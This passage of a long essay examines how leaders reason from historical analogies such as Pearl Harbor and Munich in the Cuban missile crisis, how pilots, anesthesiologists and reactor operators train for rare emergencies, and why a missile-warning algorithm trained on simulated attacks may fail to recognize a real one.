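Specialists also tend to draw analogies from the cases they know best. In a debate on War on the Rocks (2017) about who in North Korea might control its nuclear weapons, two analysts compared the country with Pakistan. A third compared it with the Soviet Union, and admitted that this was simply the foreign case he knew best. He proposed settling the matter by looking at how Pakistan and the Soviet Union differed and which of them North Korea resembled on those points, which is a good method but requires someone who knows both cases.

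### Pearl Harbor and the air strike

On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers wanted a sudden air strike to destroy the missiles before anyone could fire them. That evening General Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, said that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor frightened him: "This isn't the end; this is the beginning." Japan's attack in 1941 had led to almost four years of war.

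The next day Carter's superior, John McCone, used Pearl Harbor as a moral argument. He warned in a memo that a strike without notice would leave the United States with a "Pearl Harbor indictment". He wanted to give the Soviets and Cubans 24 hours to start removing the missiles, and to bomb them if they did not.

The transcripts that Naftali and Zelikow (2001) edited for *The Presidential Recordings* show the argument spreading. On October 18 George Ball, the under secretary of state, said that striking without warning was the sort of thing one expected of the Soviet Union. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, agreed that it would be "a hell of a burden to carry". Two days earlier he had wanted to invade and wondered aloud about inventing a pretext, using the analogy of the battleship Maine, whose sinking in 1898 helped start a war with Spain.

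President Kennedy tried to avoid the comparison with Pearl Harbor. If he announced on Friday that the missiles were there and destroyed them on Saturday, he said, "It isn't Pearl Harbor in that sense". When General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack could be ready on the 21st, Kennedy remarked that Sunday had "historic disadvantages". He was joking about a very superficial likeness, that Pearl Harbor had also been attacked on a Sunday.

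The comparison with Pearl Harbor helped the advisers notice how a strike on Cuba would look to allies and later generations, but they paid less attention to how the two attacks differed. Tierney argues that the attacks were not morally alike, partly because Castro and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, already thought an American attack quite likely after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961.

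The moral argument also left out the worst danger, which was Soviet retaliation. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, expected the bombing to kill at least several hundred Soviet citizens, and thought Khrushchev would then have to respond strongly. A day's notice would have answered the objection about Pearl Harbor, but it would have answered McNamara's only if Khrushchev had used the day to get his people out. Carter's version of the analogy was more useful because it dealt with what would follow the first attack.

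Tierney thinks the moral analogy alone was enough to make Kennedy reject a strike without warning. The evidence is stronger for Ball and Robert Kennedy than for the president. On the recordings of October 18 and 19, the president worries mostly about Berlin and the European allies. Even on October 21, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he told the military to be ready to carry out the air strike any time from the next morning, over his brother's objection that it would be a Pearl Harbor.

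Memoirs made the story neater. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) wrote that while listening to the case for an air strike, he passed the president a note saying he now knew how Tojo, Japan's wartime leader, had felt. The president's aide Theodore Sorensen also told the story, but said the note came to him. Tierney doubts both the timing and the existence of the note, which nobody has found.

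Pearl Harbor also offers a lesson about missing the signs of an attack. *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) compared the weeks before the two events as problems of warning. A president who heard at night that missiles were on their way would probably think of this lesson and be more inclined to believe the report. Pearl Harbor, which in 1962 was an argument against attacking first, could then become an argument for launching before it is too late. The many false alarms are a closer match to what the president would have been told, but few presidents have heard much about them.

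### Munich and the blockade

By October 19 Kennedy was leaning toward a naval blockade to keep more weapons from reaching Cuba. He met the Joint Chiefs that morning, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told him the blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, hoping to avoid a war, but war began the next year. The comparison was also personal, because Kennedy's father had been ambassador in London at the time and his support for appeasement had disgraced him.

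With Munich in mind, LeMay worried that Khrushchev would take restraint for weakness and press harder on West Berlin, which American troops were defending deep inside communist East Germany. The worry was reasonable, and Kennedy shared it. But Hitler could not have destroyed American cities in 1938, and Kennedy reminded the chiefs that the Soviets already could, killing perhaps 80 or 100 million people. LeMay's comparison also treated anything short of an attack as giving in. Yet a blockade meant stopping Soviet ships by force, and Kennedy's advisers had debated the day before whether it would require a declaration of war.

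Kennedy drew a different parallel, with 1956, when the Soviet Union crushed a revolt in Hungary while Britain and France were attacking Egypt. He feared that Khrushchev would use an American attack on Cuba to take Berlin in the same way. LeMay replied with Lebanon, where US Marines had landed in 1958 without opposition and the Soviets had done nothing. Each man had picked a case that supported him. The Marines in Lebanon had not killed any Russians, whereas bombing Cuba would. Seizing Berlin would also have been far more dangerous for Khrushchev than crushing the Hungarian revolt, because there had been no American troops in Hungary and the garrison in Berlin would have fought.

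In the same 45-minute meeting, Admiral George Anderson brought up Korea, and Taylor compared the US base at Guantánamo with Quemoy, an island off China that Chinese guns had been shelling since 1958. In Naftali and Zelikow's transcript, the speakers move through the meeting's five historical parallels without stopping to work out how each differed from Cuba.

Three days later Kennedy announced the blockade on television. "The 1930s taught us a clear lesson," he said, which was that unchecked aggression leads to war (quoted in *Cold war crisis in Camelot*, Times Higher Education, 1998). LeMay had used Munich to argue against the blockade, and Kennedy now used it to justify one. Munich could support both positions because its lesson is to be firm, without specifying how firm.

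### The Guns of August

Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how the First World War began, came out in the spring of 1962 and impressed Kennedy. Taylor recalled in his memoirs that the president often cited it as evidence that generals tend to have a single solution (quoted in Library of America, 2012). In 1914 the leaders had to choose between doing nothing and carrying out an inflexible war plan. Critics of preset nuclear options fear that a president today would face a similar choice.

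The book gave Kennedy a reason to prefer steps he could control. On October 19 he told the chiefs, "We've got to have some degree of control." A blockade let him act, wait for Khrushchev's answer, and decide what to do next.

A leader who thinks only of 1914 may forget that some wars begin because a government wants one. Better communication would not have stopped Hitler. The London Review of Books essay *And after we've struck Cuba* credits the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis to the lessons of Munich rather than those of 1914. On that reading, Kennedy had learned from the 1930s to say what he wanted, ignore bluster and keep up the pressure.

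There is decent evidence that Kennedy thought about 1914. History News Network's *The Book That Stopped an Outbreak of Nuclear War* quotes a letter he sent Khrushchev that July, three months before the crisis, about how often misunderstanding had led to war. It is much harder to show that Tuchman's book changed what he did. According to Tierney, the Kennedy brothers discussed the origins of the First World War toward the end of the crisis, when the blockade was already in place. The book may have strengthened a caution the president would have had anyway.

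### The crisis becomes the model

The crisis ended on October 28, when Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. It has since become the standard case for studying how a president should behave when nuclear war is possible. One good reason, which Dobbs gives in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, is that no comparable presidential decision is so well documented. He also acknowledges that some scholars doubt the crisis has much to offer leaders now.

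The war in Ukraine revived the analogy with the Cuban missile crisis. In October 2022 President Biden told a group of donors that the world had not faced the prospect of Armageddon since Kennedy and the missile crisis. Later that month Defense Priorities' *Forget the myths* (2022) attacked commentators who wanted the president to follow Kennedy's approach, and called the analogy faulty and dangerous. In March, a column in The Jewish Chronicle had asked whether Tuchman could save the world again, reusing the analogy with 1914 that Kennedy had taken from her work.

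In both the Cuban missile crisis and the 2022 crisis over Ukraine, leaders in Moscow and Washington had to avoid a nuclear war, and neither side wanted to back down in public. But Kennedy faced missiles he could see in photographs, in a place where the US Navy was far stronger. In 2022 Russia was already fighting a large war on its own border against a country without nuclear weapons, and Biden had no equivalent of the blockade.

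What a leader copies from Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis depends on which account of it they accept. The early accounts, many by his friends and aides, described an American victory won by brilliant crisis management. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reports that historians now see a dangerous draw, reached through a late compromise and good luck. In return for Khrushchev's withdrawal, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly told Moscow that it would remove its own missiles from Turkey. Kennedy had suggested that trade to his advisers as early as October 18. People who learned about the crisis without knowing of the secret promise concluded that toughness works, and a leader who tried to repeat Kennedy's success on that basis would have left out a concession that helped produce it.

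Historians also disagree about how the crisis started. According to Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Sheldon Stern, longtime historian at the Kennedy Library, concluded that Kennedy's government bore "a substantial share of the responsibility". If he is right, the most valuable lesson might be what a president should avoid doing in the years before a crisis, which does not help once one has begun. Stern also compared *Thirteen Days* with the tapes of the meetings and found it unreliable. In *Historical Analogies*, Richards warned readers to handle analogies with care but also urged George W. Bush to study "Thirteen Days" (the title of both the memoir and a later film) closely.

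### A few cases that all ended well

Historical crises poorly meet the two conditions for skilled intuition. Nuclear-armed states have had perhaps a couple of dozen serious confrontations with each other, depending on what one counts, and these differ in almost every respect. That is far too few for anyone to learn which signs reliably precede which outcomes.

Historical cases also give poor feedback. The peaceful end of the missile crisis is weak evidence that Kennedy chose well. Suppose a careful policy had a 98% chance of avoiding nuclear war and a reckless one had an 80% chance. An observer who initially thought a president equally likely to have followed either policy, and then saw a peaceful ending, should raise the probability that the policy was careful only from 50% to about 55%.

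Adding more crises is of limited help. If each of twenty crises had carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 36% chance that all twenty ended without one. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, thinks the events of 1962 could easily have escalated into an all-out exchange, and the record of peaceful endings cannot disprove this.

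All of these cases also ended without nuclear war, so leaders cannot study a crisis in which threats, delay or compromise led to one. Hogarth's hiring manager had the same problem, because he never saw how the applicants he rejected would have performed. A president might copy something that every past leader did and never learn that it was dangerous each time.

Leaders can find plenty of failures to learn from before 1945. Kennedy and his advisers most often used Munich, Pearl Harbor and July 1914, which all ended in disaster or led to it. Learning from such failures is probably better than copying a success. Tierney points out that analogies with past wrongs are more useful for eliminating options than for supporting them, and ruling out a bad option takes less knowledge than finding a good one. But nobody in those cases had to fear losing most of his country's cities within an hour, so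 the cases are a poor guide to how leaders behave under that fear.

*Another Munich crisis?*, published in The Strategist, still defends analogies, arguing that although reasoning by analogy is flawed, history is all that is left to inform a decision in a crisis. That is nearly true of choosing a response, but less true of judging a warning, because officers can compare the sensors with one another.

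### Likenesses, differences and unknowns

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who advised several presidents, and the historian Ernest May proposed a remedy in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. Before anyone discussed what to do, the staff would write down what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming. When somebody offered an analogy, the staff would list how it resembled the present case and how it differed. May wanted at least three of each. According to War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight*, the two men hoped this would become routine staff work and slow the "plunge toward action".

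It is a modest method, and people have used it on the missile crisis itself. Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, followed their advice and listed similarities and differences between the tensions of 1962 and the invasion of Ukraine, while admitting that its list was limited. If a staff compared the missile crisis with a missile warning, their lists might look like this:

| Likenesses | Differences | Unclear during the warning |
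|---|---|---|
| A mistake could start a nuclear war | Kennedy knew the missiles were real | Whether there is an attack |
| Military advisers may argue that delay is costly | Kennedy had six days before he announced a decision | Who launched it, and why |
| The leader must guess how the other side will react | Kennedy could begin with a step he could reverse | How many forces would survive a wait |

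The first difference matters most. Kennedy's advisers argued about how to respond to missiles that analysts had photographed and identified. A president who receives a warning must first decide whether to believe it, and can learn almost nothing about that decision from the history of the missile crisis.

Neustadt and May also recommended finding out the history of the issue itself. In 1979 President Carter's officials treated a Soviet brigade that had been in Cuba since 1962 as a new challenge, and Brzezinski's staff suggested to reporters that Moscow was testing the president. Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara, who had been secretaries of state and defense in 1962, could have explained the brigade's history in a telephone call, but The New York Review of Books reports that nobody thought to ask them.

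Carter's officials had weeks to make that call. The advisers in 1962 had six days before the blockade speech, and Robert Kennedy took about two of them to move from wanting an invasion to worrying about a second Pearl Harbor. In Blair's timetable, a president would have about seven minutes. Nobody can fairly compare two historical events in that time while also choosing from a list of attacks, and an adviser who tried would probably just list a few similarities to whatever event he already had in mind.

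The first set of lists might fit, though, because it requires no history. During the Oregon alarm of October 1979, the officers could have gone through it in under a minute. They knew that one radar had reported a track with high confidence, it was unclear whether the other two radars should have seen the object, and they presumed it was a missile. Listing these separately would have shown them what to ask next.

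The longer comparison would have to be ready beforehand. Staff could prepare a page on the main false alarms, listing the similarities and differences to look for, so that a president who thought of Pearl Harbor would also have the false alarm of November 1979 in front of him. They would have to write it carefully, because the next false alarm will probably look different.

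## How aviation, anesthesia and nuclear power train for emergencies few will meet

Most airline pilots never lose both engines, most anesthesiologists never see the most feared reaction to their drugs, and most reactor operators never face a damaged core. They get their experience of these emergencies by rehearsing them, often in simulators, and researchers have measured how well the practice works.

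### Pilots who know what is coming

In 2013, NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a test of this training. They put eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, and all eighteen responded correctly to emergencies presented as in their regular training. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

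In a routine drill, the pilots know which failure is coming and when, so they practice the response but rarely practice recognizing that they need it. "People don't just have these recognition skills," Geven said. In Klein's terms, the pilots had learned the action but not the cues that should bring it to mind.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, checked how surprised pilots were, which Casner's team had not done. Twenty pilots each faced the same stall twice. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. In one run, the pilots knew they would stall at a landmark. In the other, the researchers told the pilots they were about to test an illusion of balance, and the stall began while the pilots were looking away to rate how sick they felt.

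The essential first step in recovering from a stall is to push the nose down. Sixteen of the twenty pilots did this first when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. No pilot followed the procedure better when surprised. All of them still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. They had practiced only briefly beforehand, so fuller training might have held up better.

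Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they see, while startle is the body's reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots respond to spoken numbers while they flew through events such as an engine failure and a lightning strike. The more startled the pilots said they were, the more slowly they responded. Surprise was not significantly associated with their speed. Startle may explain why Petrov at first just sat and stared at his screen.

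According to a research report from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, startled pilots can also discard well-learned procedures for "the first thing that comes to mind". Klein's commanders did well with the first action they thought of, but that action came from recognizing the situation.

Training can help pilots manage startle and surprise. According to EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, pilots who learned a technique for this gathered information better after unexpected events. Classroom teaching with simulator coaching worked much better than classroom teaching alone. *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots who use a similar technique, the Reset Method, on real flights. They generally thought it helped, though their opinions are weaker evidence than measurements of what they did.

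### Practice that varies

Another Dutch experiment tested whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour in an unfamiliar simulated aircraft, practicing engine and rudder failures. Half repeated each failure in the same form, and the instructor told them in advance what would go wrong. The other half knew only that something would go wrong, and the wind varied along with the timing and side of the failures.

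The researchers then gave all the pilots a new combination of failures. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. The varied group had taken longer to identify what was wrong during practice, so an instructor who judged the methods by how smoothly practice went could have preferred the worse one.

The study was small and did not test how long the benefit lasted. The two groups also did about equally well on a second surprise, a faulty airspeed reading unrelated to anything the pilots had practiced. The pilots seem to have learned from varied practice how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, but not how to handle surprises in general.

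Airlines also cannot write a procedure for every surprise. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review of the evidence written for the US aviation regulator, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that advanced aircraft can get into too many different states for "if-then" checklists to cover them all. As automation improves, the emergencies that remain will probably be rarer and less like one another. Missile-warning crews have much the same problem with new faults.

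### Two flights in 2009

On January 15, 2009, geese knocked out both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 less than 3,000 feet above New York. Captain Chesley Sullenberger and his first officer had about three and a half minutes. Their checklist was written for engine failure above 20,000 feet, and they got through about a third of it. Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived.

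Airlines had generally practiced double engine failures at high altitude, where pilots have time to restart an engine, so the crew had not rehearsed this emergency. But they knew how an airliner glides and how to keep it from stalling. Sullenberger also started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before he reached that step in the checklist. This kept the plane's computerized flight protections working, and starting the unit would have done little harm if he had misjudged the problem.

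Investigators could test Sullenberger's decision afterward. In a simulator, some pilots managed to return to LaGuardia Airport if they turned back immediately, but the attempt ended in a crash when investigators added 35 seconds for recognizing the failure and deciding. The investigators knew enough about the aircraft to work out what would have happened if Sullenberger had turned back, but nobody can work out what would have happened if Kennedy had chosen differently in 1962.

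Less than five months later, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The false readings lasted less than a minute, but the autopilot disconnected and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people aboard. Halldale's *First Look* lists the crash among the accidents to which startle and surprise may have contributed.

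The pilots had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. It gives a nose angle and an engine setting that keep the plane flying safely while the crew work out which readings are wrong. French investigators found that neither copilot had trained in the procedure at high altitude.

The aircraft also gave them misleading feedback. Its computers treated very low airspeed readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning, although the stall had worsened. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who trusted the warning could have learned in those few minutes not to lower the nose.

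### A reaction most anesthesiologists never see

Malignant hyperthermia is an inherited disorder that certain anesthetic gases and a muscle-relaxing drug can set off. The patient's muscles release too much calcium and burn energy uncontrollably. Carbon dioxide levels and heart rate rise, the muscles stiffen, and the body overheats. The treatment is to stop the gas and give the drug dantrolene. Death rates have fallen from 80% in the 1960s to about 10%, according to *Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia* (Neville, de Almeida and colleagues, 2025).

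Malignant hyperthermia occurs in an estimated one in 50,000 to 100,000 adult operations under anesthesia. An anesthesiologist who gives 800 adults a general anesthetic every year for thirty years, or 24,000 in all, would have between about a 21% and 38% chance of ever seeing a case. But a thousand such anesthesiologists would see 240 to 480 cases in total. From these cases, anesthesiologists can learn which signs come first and whether the drug dantrolene works, and teach this to people who will never see a case.

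Neville and colleagues tested fifteen pairs of trainee anesthesiologists on a simulated case of malignant hyperthermia, using a mannequin whose readings changed with their treatment. Only three of the thirty trainees had met a confirmed or suspected case. Pairs with a poster or a phone app averaged 83 points out of 95 for technical skill, compared with 74 for pairs working from memory. Every pair stopped the trigger and gave dantrolene in time.

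The difference in technical scores was barely significant, with five pairs in each group. The trainees had also taken a two-hour class on malignant hyperthermia the week before, so they had good reason to suspect it as soon as the mannequin's carbon dioxide rose. Like Casner's first test, the study shows that people can treat an emergency they are expecting, but it is weaker evidence that they would recognize one on an ordinary day.

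### Checklists for a crisis

The best-known trial of checklists for such emergencies is Arriaga, Bader and colleagues' *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013). The researchers note that crises such as cardiac arrest are common in large hospitals but can be rare for any one clinician. Seventeen operating-room teams went through 106 simulated crises, half with checklists and half from memory. They missed 6% of the key steps with checklists and 23% without, according to Becker's ASC, a trade publication. In the malignant hyperthermia simulation, teams with the checklist completed all seven key steps, according to Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management*.

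A more recent trial by Ebnali Harari, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence*, found a smaller benefit. The 24 teams missed 29.8% of critical steps when working from memory, 18.3% with a paper checklist and 15.1% with a checklist displayed in a headset. The headset was only slightly better than paper, and heart-rate measurements suggested that it may have made the anesthesiologists' work more mentally demanding.

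These trials counted missed steps, not deaths. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* notes that researchers have mainly studied crisis checklists in simulation, because real emergencies are rare and unexpected. Still, the steps come from the treatment of real patients, so completing more of them should help.

A checklist is much less useful to someone who picks the wrong one. In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au asked sixteen Boeing 737 pilots to work through failures for which they had memorized the first steps. Some misidentified the failure or chose the wrong checklist. One answer is to organize checklists around visible signs rather than causes. A paper checklist clearly helped teams in Ebnali Harari's trial, including when the crisis was an unexplained fall in blood pressure and oxygen.

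### Three Mile Island

The nuclear power industry made this change throughout its emergency procedures after an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. A control panel light wrongly suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators had been trained to fear overfilling the system, so when they saw a high water level in one part of it, they cut back the emergency cooling. They took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

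The plant had a procedure for a loss of coolant, but the operators had to recognize that they were losing coolant before they could use it. They saw the water level rising while the pressure fell. The simulator they had trained on could not produce that combination, according to the presidential commission that investigated, so practicing on it could not have taught them what the combination meant.

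US regulators then required procedures based on symptoms. In a common version, the crew repeatedly check six safety functions: whether the chain reaction has stopped, the core is cool, its heat has somewhere to go, the reactor vessel and the containment building are intact, and there is enough water. If one is failing, they follow steps to restore it, whatever the cause. They still try to diagnose the fault, and follow a separate procedure once they have, but they can protect the core before they know what is wrong.

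Nuclear crews still have to think for themselves when procedures do not fully cover an emergency. In a 1990s study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Paul Lewis watched crews at two plants handle simulated emergencies of this kind. In a number of cases, the crews coped because they had worked out what was happening and planned ahead.

A later international study used a research simulator at Halden, in Norway. Fourteen licensed crews had to find and isolate a leak between the reactor's cooling water and its steam system. Thirteen succeeded within the time allowed in the simple version, but only seven did in a harder version that lacked the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak. Another test repeated part of the Three Mile Island accident. Seven crews had a leaking relief valve that their panel showed as closed, and none of them ordered the backup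 valve shut within five minutes. The other seven crews, whose panel showed the valve as open, all did so.

These crews had better procedures and simulators than the operators in 1979, and some had probably studied the accident. A false reading still misled them, at least for a while, because the procedures depend on the readings. A symptom-based procedure for nuclear alerts would be just as vulnerable to a false display if officers could not check it against the sensors.

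### What a missile-warning simulator can teach

The training works in all three professions partly because designers can check their simulators against reality. Engineers know how an airliner glides and how water boils in a reactor, and doctors have recorded real cases of malignant hyperthermia. The Three Mile Island accident exposed an important error in a simulator and showed engineers what to correct.

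Sensor faults in missile warning can meet the same standard. A simulator can show a crew the moon's echo on a radar, sunlight on high clouds, or the random twos that the failed chip produced. Designers can replay what the officers saw without knowing what caused the fault, so even the unexplained failure of November 1979 would make a good exercise. Real missile launches are equally suitable, because crews have recordings of thousands of them.

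The pilot experiments suggest that instructors using this material should mix faults with real launches, vary the details and not announce which is coming. The officers can know they are in an exercise, as the pilots with varied practice did, as long as they don't know what they will see. The training can therefore run on a separate system, which avoids the false alarms that test data have caused on live screens.

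Such training could make officers better at telling a fault from a missile, but not at recognizing a nuclear attack, since varied practice did not help the pilots with a problem outside what they had practiced. A simulator can include an attack, but its designers would have to base it on doctrine, wargames and conventional wars, because no model of the decision to attack has ever correctly predicted a nuclear one.

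Varying the simulated attacks would still help. Petrov's training taught him to expect hundreds of missiles. An officer who had practiced with five missiles, with fifty, and with one near the capital would be less likely to assume that a real attack must match a single scenario. But nobody knows how likely each kind of attack is, and officers might judge that by how often each one appears in training.

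Rehearsing an emergency too often can also be a problem. Airlines can rehearse engine failures far more often than they happen, because a pilot who suspects one too readily usually does little harm. But a missile-warning crew that had seen an attack in half of its exercises might be too ready to report one.

### Near misses in one direction

Pilots, doctors and reactor operators also learn from near-disasters. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency cooling, much as operators at Three Mile Island would in March 1979 when the same kind of valve stuck open there. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power, and its operators found the leak in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to warn operators, but no warning reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

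Air France was also slow to act on what it knew. Ice had caused other airliners to lose their airspeed readings, and the airline had ordered new sensors, but the first arrived less than a week before Flight 447 crashed.

Near misses therefore help only if someone records them and tells the people who will face the next one. Missile-warning organizations have often done this badly, as NORAD's lack of early records and Soviet secrecy showed. Better records would cost little and would let new officers learn from past near misses, much as anesthesiologists learn from their colleagues' cases.

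But false alarms are near misses only for the error of reporting an attack that isn't happening. Learning how a crew might miss a real attack would require cases in which officers almost dismissed one. Davis-Besse could have provided a warning because the valve really was open. Crews who warn forces abroad may have some comparable cases from conventional wars, such as a missile they first took for something harmless, but no such cases exist for a nuclear attack.

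### Acting before anyone is sure

The clearest difference is in what people can safely do while still in doubt. Neville and colleagues advise treating malignant hyperthermia once a team suspects it, even if the patient shows few signs of it. Suppose dantrolene lowers a patient's risk of death from 80% to 10% and, for illustration, that giving it by mistake kills one patient in a thousand. A doctor should then give it whenever the odds of malignant hyperthermia are better than 1 to 700, a chance of about 0.14%.

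Better monitoring probably explains part of the fall in deaths. But even if dantrolene saved only ten patients in a hundred, the doctor should give it when the chance of malignant hyperthermia is about 1%. The threshold was 99% in the earlier example of a leader deciding whether to launch.

| Early action | Harm if the emergency is not real | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the anesthetic gas and use another drug | Some delay in the operation | Yes |
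| Give dantrolene | Muscle weakness, and perhaps a delay in finding the real problem | Mostly, as it wears off |
| Leave a reactor's emergency cooling on | Possible overfilling and strain on the equipment | Yes, by reducing the flow |
| Start the bombers' engines | Another country may notice and take alarm | Yes, though not the alarm |
| Launch nuclear missiles | Nuclear war | No |

Waiting has its own dangers, as supporters of prompt launch argue, but those dangers do not make it safe to launch on a false warning. A doctor who gives dantrolene by mistake can still look for the real problem, but a president who launched by mistake would have caused a problem far worse than any false alarm.

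A symptom-based procedure for an alert could begin with steps that are useful whether or not the attack is real. Officers would check that the president could still reach the forces, move possible successors to safety, compare satellite and radar data, and prepare bombers that could be called back. These steps would protect the president's ability to decide later, much as emergency cooling protects a reactor's core while operators are still looking for the leak.

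Even this would be harder than running a reactor, because a reactor behaves the same way whatever its operators fear. Another government might see bombers taking off and leaders leaving the capital, and conclude that the United States was about to attack. Planners would have to choose steps that are hard to see or that the other side already knows are routine. They could test some of this in advance, such as how long it takes to reach a successor, but not how a frightened government would interpret what it saw.

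## What a warning algorithm can learn without a real attack

An algorithm that learns to recognize an attack from examples would have to get those examples from the same kind of simulation used in officers' exercises. A computer can run through a few hundred simulated alerts in an afternoon, as many as an officer might rehearse in a career, but they would not make up for the lack of real attacks to learn from.

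### Reading sensors and judging intent

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that defense ministries and intelligence agencies around the world are exploring ways for AI to support human judgment in a crisis. The uses range from finding patterns in intelligence to planning for contingencies. The United States is modernizing the network that carries its nuclear warnings and orders, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) examines AI's part in that work. *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025), by STRATCOM's commander at the time, lists operating that network among the command's responsibilities.

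All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Those promises still leave room for machines before that decision. A machine could process sensor data to identify whether something is a missile and where it is going. It could also assess intent, combining the sensor data with intelligence and political information to estimate whether an enemy has begun a nuclear war.

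Computers have processed sensor data for decades, and one was behind Petrov's false alarm in 1983. Using them to assess intent is much newer, though the KGB tried it in the 1970s.

### Five conditions for an algorithm

Kahneman and Klein disagree about how much to favor formal methods, but they agree that five conditions must be met before an algorithm can replace human judgment. The table applies these conditions to the two jobs.

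| Condition | Detecting and tracking a launch | Recognizing a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know which variables matter | Yes: heat, position and speed | Perhaps the size and targets, and political signs that nobody has tested |
| They can measure the outcome reliably | Yes: the object keeps flying and comes down | Only when the answer is no |
| They have many similar cases | Thousands of launches | None |
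| The benefit justifies the cost | Probably, since minutes matter | Unclear, because a mistake could start a war |
| Conditions are unlikely to change | Physics does not, but missiles do | Enemies can change their plans |

Launch detection meets the conditions fairly well, and a machine might also do it better than a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts with formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Algorithms have an advantage in very predictable settings where people fail mainly because their attention lapses, such as a night shift spent watching for missiles.

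Algorithms also do better than people where the cues are weak, because people overlook weak cues or use them inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein give the example of bank loans. Few borrowers default and no single sign predicts who will, yet formulas have largely replaced loan officers, and the decisions have become fairer and faster. A bank can build its formula because it has records of borrowers who defaulted. Judging a government's intentions is arguably also a task with weak cues, but developers have no such records of nuclear attacks, so they could not find out which cues come before one.

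A developer could build an algorithm that imitates the judgments of NORAD's commanders without needing a real attack. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg did something similar with 29 clinicians, who judged from the results of a personality test which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. He built a formula to imitate each clinician, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because they were more consistent.

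Goldberg's clinicians had given both answers, but as far as the public record shows, NORAD's commanders have never judged a nuclear attack on North America to be real. A formula that imitated them would therefore always answer no. The developer could add their answers from exercises, but then the formula would reproduce their reactions to scripted attacks.

### Training on test flights and simulated attacks

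To train an algorithm, developers usually collect examples and label each with the right answer. The algorithm produces an answer for each example, compares it with the label, and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the errors. The developers hold back some examples to test the finished algorithm.

An algorithm can learn to track missiles well even if some of its training examples are simulated. Gravity and air resistance affect a missile the same way in a test flight and in a war, and developers can check a simulated flight against a real one. An algorithm trained only on missiles that coast along a predictable arc might do badly with a new weapon that maneuvers, but developers could correct it after watching a few tests.

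An attack is hard to simulate because someone has to decide how many missiles the enemy would fire, at what and when. Suppose developers write 10,000 simulated attacks, nearly all with more than a hundred missiles, and mix them with recordings of real launches, nearly all of one or two. The program could then separate attacks from harmless launches almost perfectly by counting missiles. It would also do very well on the examples held back for testing, because they have the same difference in missile numbers. If an enemy then attacked with five missiles, the program might classify the launch as harmless.

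In this example all the attacks are simulated and all the harmless launches are real, so the program could also learn to identify attacks by small traces of the simulator, such as unusually clean data. Developers can prevent this by also simulating harmless launches and adding realistic noise. Varying the attacks would help too, as it would for officers, but developers would still have to guess how often each kind should appear.

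Computer scientists use the term "distribution shift" for a mismatch between training data and the real world. Petrov's false alarm was a similar failure, although the Soviet designers had probably written the system's rules by hand. They could correct the system after the false alarm, but developers could learn what a detector gets wrong about a real nuclear attack only after one had happened.

Developers can also train the program without examples of attacks, using only ordinary launches and known faults, so that it flags anything that does not fit. Like Klein's lieutenant at the strange fire, the program would detect that something was abnormal. That could usefully draw an officer's attention, but the program could not tell a new fault from an attack.

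### Fifty-nine successes in 59 trials

Suppose an algorithm goes through 59 simulated attacks and detects every one. If its true detection rate were 95%, the chance of a perfect run would be:

**0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048**

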